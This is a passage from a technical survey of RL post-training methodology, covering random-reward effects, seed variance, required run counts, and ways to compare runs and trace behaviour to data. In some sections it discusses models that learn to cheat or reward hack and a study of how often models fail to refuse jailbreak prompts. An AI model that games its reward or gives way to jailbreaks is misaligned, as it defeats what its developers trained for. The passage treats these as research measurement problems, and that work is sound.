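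A larger gain in score doesn't always mean a larger gain in reasoning. According to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma nearly tripled their accuracy even when the researchers counted first answers as well as last ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Llama and Gemma discovered new behaviour, while Qwen sharpened what it already did. RL also changed how Llama and Gemma wrote their reasoning, as measured by how well a model could guess the final answer from part of it. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, RL had almost no such effect on Qwen. Llama's poor results under the recipes above therefore don't apply to all RL training.

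### When the reward is random

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math with rewards that were random or favoured incorrect answers, and its scores on mathematics benchmarks still rose. Other model families benefited less consistently. As Clay and colleagues recount, Qwen2.5-Math also began to reason in code more often, which suggested that pretraining had determined the form of the new behaviour.

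Random rewards are an extreme case of degeneracy. If a fair coin flip determines whether each rollout earns 1 or 0, every policy has the same expected reward, 0.5, including one that is good at mathematics and one that writes nonsense.

It can't push consistently in one direction either. For any fixed group of rollouts, swapping the heads and tails reverses every advantage, and both sets of coin flips are equally likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses this symmetry to derive the average and the spread of a basic GRPO gradient ĝ for a group of size G:

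$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's outputs. Each run takes a kind of random walk through weight space. The steps would cancel on average over many runs, but a single run still ends with different weights than it started with. F depends on the model and the prompts, so the walk does too, even though the reward doesn't.

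Researchers have proposed several reasons why such a walk might improve a model's mathematics. One is that a model samples its established habits most often, so lucky rewards strengthen them most often. But unlucky rewards weaken those habits just as often, so something else must make the strengthening outweigh the weakening.

Shao and colleagues suggested that the gains from random rewards could come from the clipping rule in GRPO, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, the upper bound for a token with a probability of 1% is 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the upper bound is 108%, so a high reward can raise its probability without ever reaching the limit. A low reward, however, stops having an effect once that token falls below 72%. Clipping would therefore favour what the model already tends to do. However,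 they also occasionally saw large gains without clipping.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the explanation was the model's accuracy, not clipping. A model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that can earn a reward by luck, so random rewards should damage it less.

Others suspected contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence of this in Qwen2.5. With newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards still produced lasting gains, but random rewards did not.

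### Two OLMo-2 checkpoints and one set of rollouts

*Probe with Participation Trophies* tests these explanations with OLMo-2 7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems and held out 200 for testing, so any gains are unlikely to come from recalling benchmark answers. They ran 500 steps of RL from different checkpoints, using either correct or random rewards. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

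| Starting checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | about 86 | 26.8 |

The last two checkpoints have the same architecture, and the later one was trained on only about 0.1% more tokens. But those extra tokens came from a more selective mixture that included grade-school mathematics, and the learning-rate schedule also changed. The gain from random rewards also varied widely. At the last checkpoint, four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

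As with OctoThinker, the starting score poorly predicted the best score a model could reach through RL. Two checkpoints from pretraining both scored 3.5%, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Even with correct rewards, training from a good checkpoint did not always succeed. In an earlier set of runs from the end of mid-training, four seeds reached 98% to 100% and a fifth reached only 21.5%.

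The later checkpoint might have gained more from random rewards because it generated better answers, or because its weights responded differently to the same answers. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and saved four answers from each to the same 500 questions. They assigned random rewards to the answers once, then trained both checkpoints on each set. They repeated this 16 times with new answers and rewards.

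The table shows all four combinations, with 16 runs in each row. "Pre" is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and "mid" is the one from mid-training. Gains and changes are in percentage points.

| Answers from | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Average change in either direction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre | Pre | 2.5% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.5–9.5% |
| Pre | Mid | 13.5% | 4.5 | 13.6 | 1.5–80.0% |
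| Mid | Pre | 2.5% | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0–14.0% |
| Mid | Mid | 13.5% | 13.7 | 14.3 | 10.5–57.0% |

Within each pair, both checkpoints trained on the same correct and incorrect answers, and the random rewards went to the same ones. Differences in answer quality therefore can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint changed more. A feedback loop, in which a model that starts to improve generates better training material for itself, can't explain it either, because the answers never changed. The researchers also left out clipping, so the effect doesn't require it. The remaining explanation is the difference between the checkpoints themselves. The same text has different probabilities under the two sets of weights, and training on it moves them in different directions.

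The experiment does not refute Chen, Li and colleagues, whose argument is about models that learn from their own rollouts. The source of the answers also affected the results here. When the mid-training checkpoint learned from its own answers, six of 16 runs gained more than ten points and none ended at 5% or below. When it learned from the other checkpoint's answers, three runs gained more than ten points and six ended at 5% or below.

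The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint changes more is stronger than the evidence that it improves more. Of the six statistical tests the researchers had planned, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, which used answers from the end of pretraining, the mid-training checkpoint changed more, in either direction, in 13 of 16 pairs (p = 0.044).

The result also depends on how the researchers extract an answer from the output. Some outputs answer the question correctly and then continue with an invented question, and the standard scorer may pick up a number from the invented part. When the researchers ignored everything after such a new question, the pretraining checkpoint's starting accuracy rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, which put it far ahead of the other checkpoint, whose accuracy rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%.

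With this scoring, the pretraining checkpoint's average score fell to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the answers, while the mid-training checkpoint's rose to 38.4% or 39.3%. Identical training therefore changed both checkpoints substantially, but in opposite directions. These scores don't show how much of any gain came from better arithmetic and how much from better presentation of answers.

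### The same random rewards with different prompts

Clay and colleagues varied the prompts instead, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 with random rewards between 0 and 1 on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. Qwen's scores rose on two benchmarks after training on the mathematics problems, as in the original finding. After training on the chatbot prompts, its score rose very little on one benchmark and fell on the other.

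OLMo 3 did not benefit from either set. After supervised fine-tuning and then about 400 steps of random rewards on broad prompts, its scores collapsed in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. With only the mathematics problems, the damage was mostly limited to mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from 65% to 62% and instruction following from 79% to 77%.

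Clay and colleagues explain the results in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's choices are. On broad prompts, random rewards reinforce many different responses, so entropy rises and the model gradually loses what it learned. On narrow prompts, entropy stays low or falls as the model becomes more likely to give its usual responses. This helps if those responses are right, as they often were for Qwen.

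The OLMo 3 result fits this account less well than it first seems to. A model that scores 86% on GSM8K usually answers such questions correctly, so making its usual responses more likely should have helped. Perhaps the 100 training problems were much harder than GSM8K and reinforced poor ways of answering that carried over. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the narrow set had a hundredth as many prompts and training repeated each one far more often. Clay and colleagues think the repetition itself contributes to the narrowing.

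The OLMo-2 experiments suggest that the instruction around a question may matter more than the question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* started from the checkpoint at the end of mid-training and replaced the arithmetic questions with strings of random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, while the other made the whole prompt random. The paper used 32 seeds for each version and tested every model on real arithmetic questions.

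With the instruction, half the runs changed by more than ten points. Four of these improved, one from 20.5% to 68.5%, and eight runs ended at 5% or below. Without the instruction, every run finished between 14.5% and 23%. The entirely random prompts also excluded digits and some math-related words, so the instruction may not be the only cause of the difference.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar contrast in smaller tests with eight seeds each. With the instruction, Qwen started at about 44% and ended between 0% and 91.5%, gaining more than ten points in four runs. Llama started at 25.5%; one run rose to 64% and three fell to 3% or below. Without the instruction, neither model gained more than ten points in any run, although two Llama runs lost more than ten.

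Random rewards were no safer for OLMo-2 with real arithmetic questions. Of 32 runs with the original questions, three gained more than ten points, and two of those finished above 75%. Fifteen ended at 5% or below. Gains could also vanish or appear late in training. One run on unrelated general-knowledge questions, still with the mathematics instruction, reached 86% by step 300 but fell back to 22.5% by step 500. Another was at 18.5% at step 400 and reached 86.5% by the end.

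## How to measure differences between runs

When the same setup was trained several times with random rewards, final accuracy ranged from below 5% to above 75%, so a few runs were enough to show that they differed. Most differences between runs are smaller, and detecting them takes more runs than researchers usually do. Models from different runs can also get the same score after learning different things, and repeating the same benchmark will not reveal this.

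### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher compares two recipes by training n runs of each. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. At the usual 5% significance level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors (z_α/2). For a true difference δ to pass this test 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger (z_β). Solving for n gives

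$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies this formula to RL experiments on one or a few GPUs, where σ was about 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

| True difference | Runs needed per recipe |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | about 99 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, while halving σ cuts it to a quarter. In one of Verma's comparisons, models with 4-bit weights varied only about a third as much between seeds as models with 16-bit weights, which reduced the runs needed from 56 to about seven. Verma also checked earlier conclusions against the formula and withdrew one, that 4-bit weights do not reduce quality, because it was based on a single seed.

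The formula needs a value for σ, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7 points. Across that range, the number of runs per recipe needed to detect a 5-point difference goes from four to about 480. Even so, the three runs were useful, because the gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, so they gave up five conclusions they had already written down.

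No single number of seeds suits every task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for RL on simulated control tasks, includes a test with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With only three seeds, the confidence bands of the competing methods overlapped for most of training, so the ranking was unclear. With ten seeds, the uncertainty was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still around 30% on the hardest.

The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that a statistical test's real error rates can differ from the stated ones when the data violate its assumptions. In RL fine-tuning, the normality assumption fails most clearly when some runs learn a behaviour and others don't.

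### When outcomes split in two

Suppose that seven of ten runs never cheat and the other three cheat on 80% of problems. The average cheating rate is 24%, with a standard deviation of 39 points, but no run has a rate close to 24%. A recipe whose runs all cheat on 24% of problems would have the same average but pose a very different risk. Reports are more informative when they give both the share of runs that cheat and how often those runs cheat. Results for the runs that learned either all nine puzzle rules or none need to be split in the same way.

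The share of runs is hard to estimate from a small sample. If a recipe leads to cheating with probability p, the chance that n runs all stay honest is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all honest | Highest cheating rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
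| 59 | 5% |

If none of three runs produces a cheating model, the recipe could still produce one more than half the time. When none of n runs produces a cheating model and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on the cheating rate is about 3/n.

Comparing two recipes on a yes-or-no outcome also takes many runs. An outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 50 points when p is one half. This is ten times Verma's σ, so detecting a difference of the same size takes about a hundred times as many runs. Distinguishing a recipe that cheats in 20% of runs from one that cheats in 40% takes about 79 runs of each.

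Some outcomes are yes-or-no only because a researcher has applied a threshold to a continuous score. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents to find a red ball in a grid world, using 30 seeds for each of two network designs. A run counted as having acquired the task if its success rate reached a threshold, usually 75%, in two evaluations in a row. Detecting a 10-point difference in final success rate would take 11 seeds per design, compared with 93 for a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquired the task. When Reveron-Fonseca re-evaluated the saved checkpoints with new random samples, the classification changed for eight of the 30 runs with the more successful design.

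A threshold does little harm if few runs score close to it, as in the puzzle game. Plotting every run's score shows whether this is the case, but very few runs are not enough to tell. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which could be ordinary scatter or a failure that affects only some runs. If the low score is a failure, one in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. Timing can also be uncertain, since a run that ends before hacking takes over gives only a lower limit on when it would do so.

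### Seeds, checkpoints and evaluations

A finished model's score also depends on which checkpoint the researcher saved and on sampling error in the benchmark. The formula for the number of runs should use only the variation between seeds. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the benchmark's sampling error, because neither measures how much a second run's score would differ.

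The sampling error of a benchmark is easy to estimate. With m independent questions and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 16 points for 36 questions, 4.4 points for 500 and 3.1 points for 1,000. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. Some of this drop was to be expected, because picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select one inflated by chance.

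To measure the different kinds of noise separately, Reveron-Fonseca tested every final model on the same 64 maps, three times each. If there are M maps and R evaluations per map, the variance between seeds in a measured score is

$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{MR}$$

The middle term is there because some runs do better on particular maps. For a language model, benchmark questions take the place of maps. Repeating the evaluation reduces only the last term, while adding maps reduces the last two. Neither reduces the first, so beyond a certain point only adding seeds helps.

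In the grid world, the benefit of repeated evaluation depended on the measure. Most of the variation in final success came from real differences between runs, so evaluating each model three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference only from 43 to 36. For the acquisition verdict, 76% of the variance was evaluation noise, so three evaluations reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46.

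Both network designs used the same 30 seeds, so Reveron-Fonseca could compare them in pairs. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed if a seed that gives good results with one design also tends to give good results with the other. Here it helped very little, because the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 12 points, roughly what unrelated runs would give. Pairing may not help much in RL fine-tuning either, because even if two recipes with the same seed share the same prompt order, their policies soon produce different rollouts.

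Variation between checkpoints matters most when training is unstable. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use a computer terminal and fix software bugs. In their main run, the average reward peaked at about 0.51 and then collapsed to about 0.13. They used a checkpoint from before the collapse. Comparing it with the last checkpoint from another run would have shown a large difference that had little to do with the seed. Runs are comparable only at the same step or at checkpoints chosen by a rule fixed in advance.

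A change in how the model generates its answers can matter more than any of these. One of Verma's trained models beat its starting model by 16.7 points when it always chose the most likely next token. With thinking mode on, it trailed the starting model by an average of 23.6 points over four seeds. More training runs would not resolve this disagreement, because the two evaluations measure different things.

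### Evidence that runs agree

Many RL runs end up with nearly the same score. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems under three rewards, which differed in how large the test inputs could be, and ran each reward with three seeds. After 6,000 steps, the share of problems solved at the first attempt had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 points or less between seeds. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was about 0.7 to 1.0 points. If σ is 0.5 points, four runs per recipe are enough to detect a 1-point difference, compared with nearly 400 at Verma's σ.

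Raoof and colleagues compared three runs of their agent. The averages ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the core benchmarks (standard deviation 0.8 points) and from 26.5% to 28.5% on the out-of-distribution benchmarks (standard deviation 1.0 points). The researchers saved the models at different steps and changed the learning rate in one run, so the runs were not exact repeats. These changes would normally increase the spread, which makes the agreement more impressive. RL had improved the core scores by about 5 points, and changing the source of the training tasks moved the average by up to 7.6 points. Both effects are much larger than the differences between the three runs.

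The agreement was weaker on individual benchmarks. Two of the runs had core averages within about half a point of each other but scored 13.5% and 8.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. This gap is the largest of nine, so it may be noise. When the researchers evaluated one checkpoint twice, most of its benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

Three similar scores are limited evidence that a fourth would be similar. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation goes from about half the measured value to 6.3 times it, so if the measured value is 0.5 points, the true value could be as high as 3.1. Zheng and colleagues have stronger evidence because they trained nine 32-billion-parameter models across three rewards. If the spread is the same under each reward, the upper limit falls to about 1.1 points. Even nine runs have more than a 5% chance of missing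 an outcome that occurs in less than about 28% of runs.

Runs can also agree on one measure but differ on another. Under the reward that used all the tests, Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models solved 61.6% of problems, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds. On the hard problems, wrong answers and crashes made up 49.0% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Part of the larger spread probably comes from the smaller number of hard problems. But the kinds of failure varied much less between seeds than between rewards. With the loosest of the three rewards, 17.3% of attempts on hard problems ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7% under the reward that used all the tests.

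Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a sharper contrast in their three Greek-reasoning models. The table shows each model's accuracy, how often it left out the final answer line the prompt required, and how much of its reasoning was in Greek.

| Seed | Accuracy | Answer line missing | Greek share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% |

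Training would look perfectly repeatable from the language alone but unrepeatable from the answer format alone. The Greek share was so stable partly because it can't exceed 100%. Reasoning length has no such limit, but it was also fairly stable, at 132 to 152 words.

These seeds changed the order of the training data and the initial weights of a small added component in supervised fine-tuning, not RL. The result is therefore an example of how unevenly a seed can affect a model's properties, but it doesn't show how often this happens in RL. Later RL training of one of the models reduced its share of missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%, and about 98% of its reasoning on Greek questions was still in Greek.

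### Comparing answers on new inputs

Two models with the same score may be near-copies, or they may have reached the score in different ways. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, discuss this problem in the nervous system's control of movement. They use "redundancy" for parts that have interchangeable effects and "degeneracy" for parts that produce the same result in one situation but can differ in another. A researcher has to change the conditions to tell the two apart. Their example is a pair of circuits from the crab stomach that behaved alike under normal conditions and under one disturbance, but behaved differently under another. One new test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that two solutions are the same.

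Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure degeneracy in recurrent networks, which process a sequence by carrying an internal state from each step to the next. They compare trained networks' weights, dynamics (how the internal state changes over time) and behaviour. According to Paclet and Duprat, the method measures behaviour by how much the networks' responses vary on out-of-distribution inputs.

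How much two runs differ can depend on whether we compare their weights or their behavior. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Conversely, a small change in the weights can reverse a decision if the model was almost undecided.

A researcher can measure how differently language models from separate runs behave by giving them all the same unfamiliar prompts and comparing their answers one by one. Average accuracy is not enough, because two models that each get 80% of questions right might fail on exactly the same questions or on entirely different ones. If they have no failures in common, exactly one of them is right on 40% of the questions.

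Zheng and colleagues found a large turnover of this kind. They mixed the weights of two trained models in different proportions to make a series of models with nearly the same overall solve rate on hard problems. But for 47.2% of the problems, some of these models found a solution and others didn't. Models next to each other in the series shared more than 80% of their solved problems, while those at opposite ends shared about 55%. The researchers sampled only ten answers per problem, so chance accounts for some of the turnover, and sampling the same model twice would show how much.

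Runs can differ in how the agent works through a task as well as in its answers. Raoof and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sources of tasks, and both trained agents improved on held-out tasks. Compared with the starting model, one agent made 31% more tool calls and wrote more than twice as much explicit reasoning, while the other made 8% fewer tool calls and wrote 42% less reasoning. These runs used different data, so the contrast is not a seed effect. The researchers compared their three similar runs only on benchmark scores, so differences in behavior between those runs could have gone unnoticed.

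Comparing runs on new inputs reveals only the differences that someone thinks to test for. In models that had learned to reward hack, for example, open-ended questions missed most of the misalignment that other tests found.

### KL divergence between runs

Comparing probabilities can reveal differences that don't yet show up in sampled answers. The KL divergence from the KL penalty can also compare two runs, with the second run in place of the reference model. For policies π₁ and π₂, the divergence after a context c is

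$$\mathrm{KL}_c = \sum_{s} \pi_1(s|c)\,\log\frac{\pi_1(s|c)}{\pi_2(s|c)}$$

where the sum covers all possible next tokens s. Averaging over many contexts gives the per-token divergence between the runs.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used this measure on Pythia, a family of small open models. It compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, throughout pretraining. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 steps, they became less alike as they began to use context, even though their predictions kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

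Agreement between the models varied widely from word to word, which the average did not show. By the end of pretraining, the models agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they were further apart than before training.

Fehlauer and colleagues explain why the correlation between models' predictions, which earlier studies often measured, can be misleading. Two untrained models have nearly identical distributions because both assign almost equal probability to every token, but their correlation is close to 0 because the small deviations from equal probability are random. Two models that rank all tokens the same way can have a correlation close to 1 even if one is much more confident than the other.

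KL is convenient for comparing RL runs from the same checkpoint because the models always use the same tokens, which KL requires, and their divergence is exactly zero at the start. The Pythia seeds began with different random weights, so their pretraining results don't indicate how far apart RL runs will move.

A low average divergence can hide an important difference. Suppose one version of the Alice and Bob model begins its answers with "Alice" 99% of the time and another does so only 1% of the time. At that token the divergence is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5. If the two models make identical predictions for the other 499 tokens of a 500-token answer, the average is only 0.009. Yet the first token determines whether the model answers or refuses. Checking the largest divergences as well as the average would reveal this difference.

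Two runs can also have a high divergence but solve every problem the same way, if they differ only in how they phrase their explanations. KL also depends on which texts the researcher uses. Two coding models could look almost identical on ordinary web pages because those pages contain no situation where one of them would cheat. Using the models' own rollouts avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which model wrote them. If the first model never cheats and the second sometimes does, KL measured on the first model's rollouts may not reflect that difference.

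### Comparing what happens inside

The two known methods for addition on a clock face illustrate what an internal comparison can reveal. The Clock method adds the numbers as angles. For 8 + 6, it adds 240° and 180° to get 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Doing this with coordinates requires multiplication, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

With the Pizza method, a network averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies toward 7 o'clock, and the network learns to map that direction to 2. The midpoint between 12 and 2 lies toward 1 o'clock, which also has to map to 2, so opposite slices of the circle stand for the same answer.

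The averaging leaves a trace in the outputs. If the numbers have angles a and b, their midpoint is at a distance of

$$\left|\cos\frac{a-b}{2}\right|$$

from the centre of a circle with radius 1. For 8 and 6, this is 0.87. For 8 and 3, it is 0.26, and for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, it is zero and the midpoint has no direction at all. Networks can make up for weak pairs by using several circles with the numbers arranged differently. They may then answer every question correctly but still be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on a circle. The Clock method has no such weakness. *The Clock and the Pizza* uses this dependence on distance as one of its tests for telling the methods apart.

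Researchers could design this test because they already had two exact hypotheses. They rarely have such hypotheses about a language model that solves mathematics problems or fixes software. A common alternative is a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some fact from a model's internal activity. If a probe works on one run and fails on another, the runs may represent different information, or the second may represent the same information in a form the probe can't detect. Runs from the same checkpoint begin with identical neurons, so a researcher can also fit a probe on one run and apply it unchanged to another.

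A probe's score on a trained network needs to be compared with its score on the untrained one. In one of Reveron-Fonseca's network designs, a probe predicted the number of steps elapsed in an episode with an R² of 0.84 after training, but the R² was already 0.52 before training. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this, Reveron-Fonseca erased the network's internal state at every step, which lowered its success rate by 28 points. Supplying the step number directly restored about 24 of those points.

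### Comparing the changed weights

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* reports that RL usually makes noticeable changes to only 5% to 30% of a network's weights. When two runs started from the same model with different seeds, about 60% of the changed weights were the same. Chance alone would give about 20%, because if each run changed a random fifth of the weights, a fifth of the first run's changed weights would also change in the second. With different datasets or algorithms, the overlap was 30% to 60%, compared with less than 15% by chance. The paper wrongly expands GRPO as "Gated PPO", which is a reason to be cautious about its exact figures.

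High overlap doesn't prove that two runs behave alike. If one run adds 0.01 to a thousand weights and another subtracts 0.01 from the same thousand, the overlap is 100% but the changes are opposite. A better comparison includes direction. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the lists of changes in each run, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2) = \frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_2\rVert}$$

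which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for the opposite changes in this example. Even a high value can't rule out a difference in behaviour, because a few weights may decide whether the model takes one path or another.

Rounding could also cause part of the overlap. In the 16-bit format that many developers use, rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight's value. Small updates would therefore show up mainly in weights that were already small. Two runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights, so their visible changes could overlap even if they learned different things.

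A more direct test is to mix the weights of two runs and evaluate the result:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$$

At α = 0 the interpolated model is run A, at α = 1 it is run B, and in between it is a blend of the two. If performance collapses in the middle, the runs lie in separate basins. This happened between BERT models that relied on shared words and those that handled word order. Zheng and colleagues found no such collapse between models trained with a loose reward and a strict one. The solve rate on hard problems stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5, a range that extends beyond both runs. However, the failures changed steadily along the way, which shows that two models in the same basin can still fail in different ways. Near the loosely rewarded model, more programs were too slow or used too much memory, and near the strictly rewarded one, more gave wrong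 answers or crashed.

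## How to trace a behaviour to its cause when runs differ

A developer who finds that a model cheats may suspect the training data. When runs of the same recipe can end differently, saying that the data caused the cheating means that it made cheating more likely. Changing the data and retraining once gives weak evidence of that, though it would be enough if every run ended the same way.

### Two datasets with the same effect

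Suppose that datasets A and B each lead to cheating in half of runs. A researcher trains one model on each. There are four equally likely results: both models cheat, neither does, only the A model does, or only the B model does. Half the time, then, the researcher sees a difference between the datasets, although there is none. In general, the chance that the two models differ is

$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$$

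where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of cheating.

If dataset A leads to cheating in 80% of runs and dataset B in 20%, then with one run of each, the chance that only the A model cheats is 64%, compared with 25% if the datasets are equivalent. That result is only about 2.6 times as likely under a very large effect as under no effect. With five runs of each, the chance that all five A models cheat and no B model does is 11% under the large effect and about 0.1% under no effect.

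A claim about one particular model is harder to support than a claim about a training recipe. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that methods for tracing behaviour to data usually predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how an existing model would have turned out with different data. Averages can still give a minimum for how many runs the data changed. If 50% of runs cheat with certain documents in the data and 10% cheat without them, at most 10 of every 100 runs would have cheated anyway. At least 40 of the 50 that cheat therefore do so because of the documents, but the percentages don't show which ones.

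### Crossing checkpoints, datasets and seeds

A crossed design trains every starting checkpoint on every dataset, with several seeds for each combination. If the seeds are independent, the variance of the results splits into four parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}} + \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}\times\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$$

The third part is the interaction, which is present when the effect of the data depends on the checkpoint. Here is an invented example, with cheating rates averaged over many seeds:

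| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 10% | 70% |

Leaving seeds aside, the checkpoint, the data and their interaction each account for exactly a third of the variance in this table. But honesty drops only when checkpoint 2 is trained on dataset B. A researcher who studied only checkpoint 2 would attribute the drop to the data, and one who used only dataset B would attribute it to the checkpoint. With one run per combination, researchers also couldn't distinguish the interaction from seed noise.

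*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of this kind on refusal behaviour. It used 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining runs per dataset and two post-training seeds per run, which made 150 models with the same architecture and 1 billion parameters each. Each pretraining run used only one dataset, so runs are nested within datasets and the design can't measure the interaction between run and dataset. Post-training used supervised fine-tuning and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from stored pairs of better and worse responses), without RL.

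The researchers then gave every model the same prompts, written to get past refusals. The data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, and the 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. They also depend on which datasets the study used, since 25 nearly identical datasets would have explained almost none of the variance.

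In 23.4% of comparisons between two datasets with one model each, the order was the reverse of that given by the averages of all six models per dataset. A single model's rate estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the spread between datasets (3.5 points). Averaging three pretraining runs per dataset reduced the error to 1.99 points.

Chang and colleagues got a different result when they compared which prompts models refused. Across prompts, refusal rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data. The data therefore had a large effect on how often models refused but little effect on which prompts they refused. The claim that "refusal comes from the data" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these is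 meant.

### Reward models as a further source of variation

When the reward comes from a trained model, that model is itself one of many that the same training setup could have produced. To study this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained T5, an older language model, five times at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times to predict preferences or judge accuracy, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

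On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. They disagreed much more about new outputs. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate responses, on two of the tasks they chose different responses more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more. As RL pushed a policy towards high scores from one reward model, agreement about its outputs fell further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

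Two reward models can disagree without affecting the policy if their scores for each prompt differ only by a constant. Training on preferences fixes only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so any constant fits the data equally well, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. Disagreement about which response is better remains after the subtraction and changes what the policy learns.

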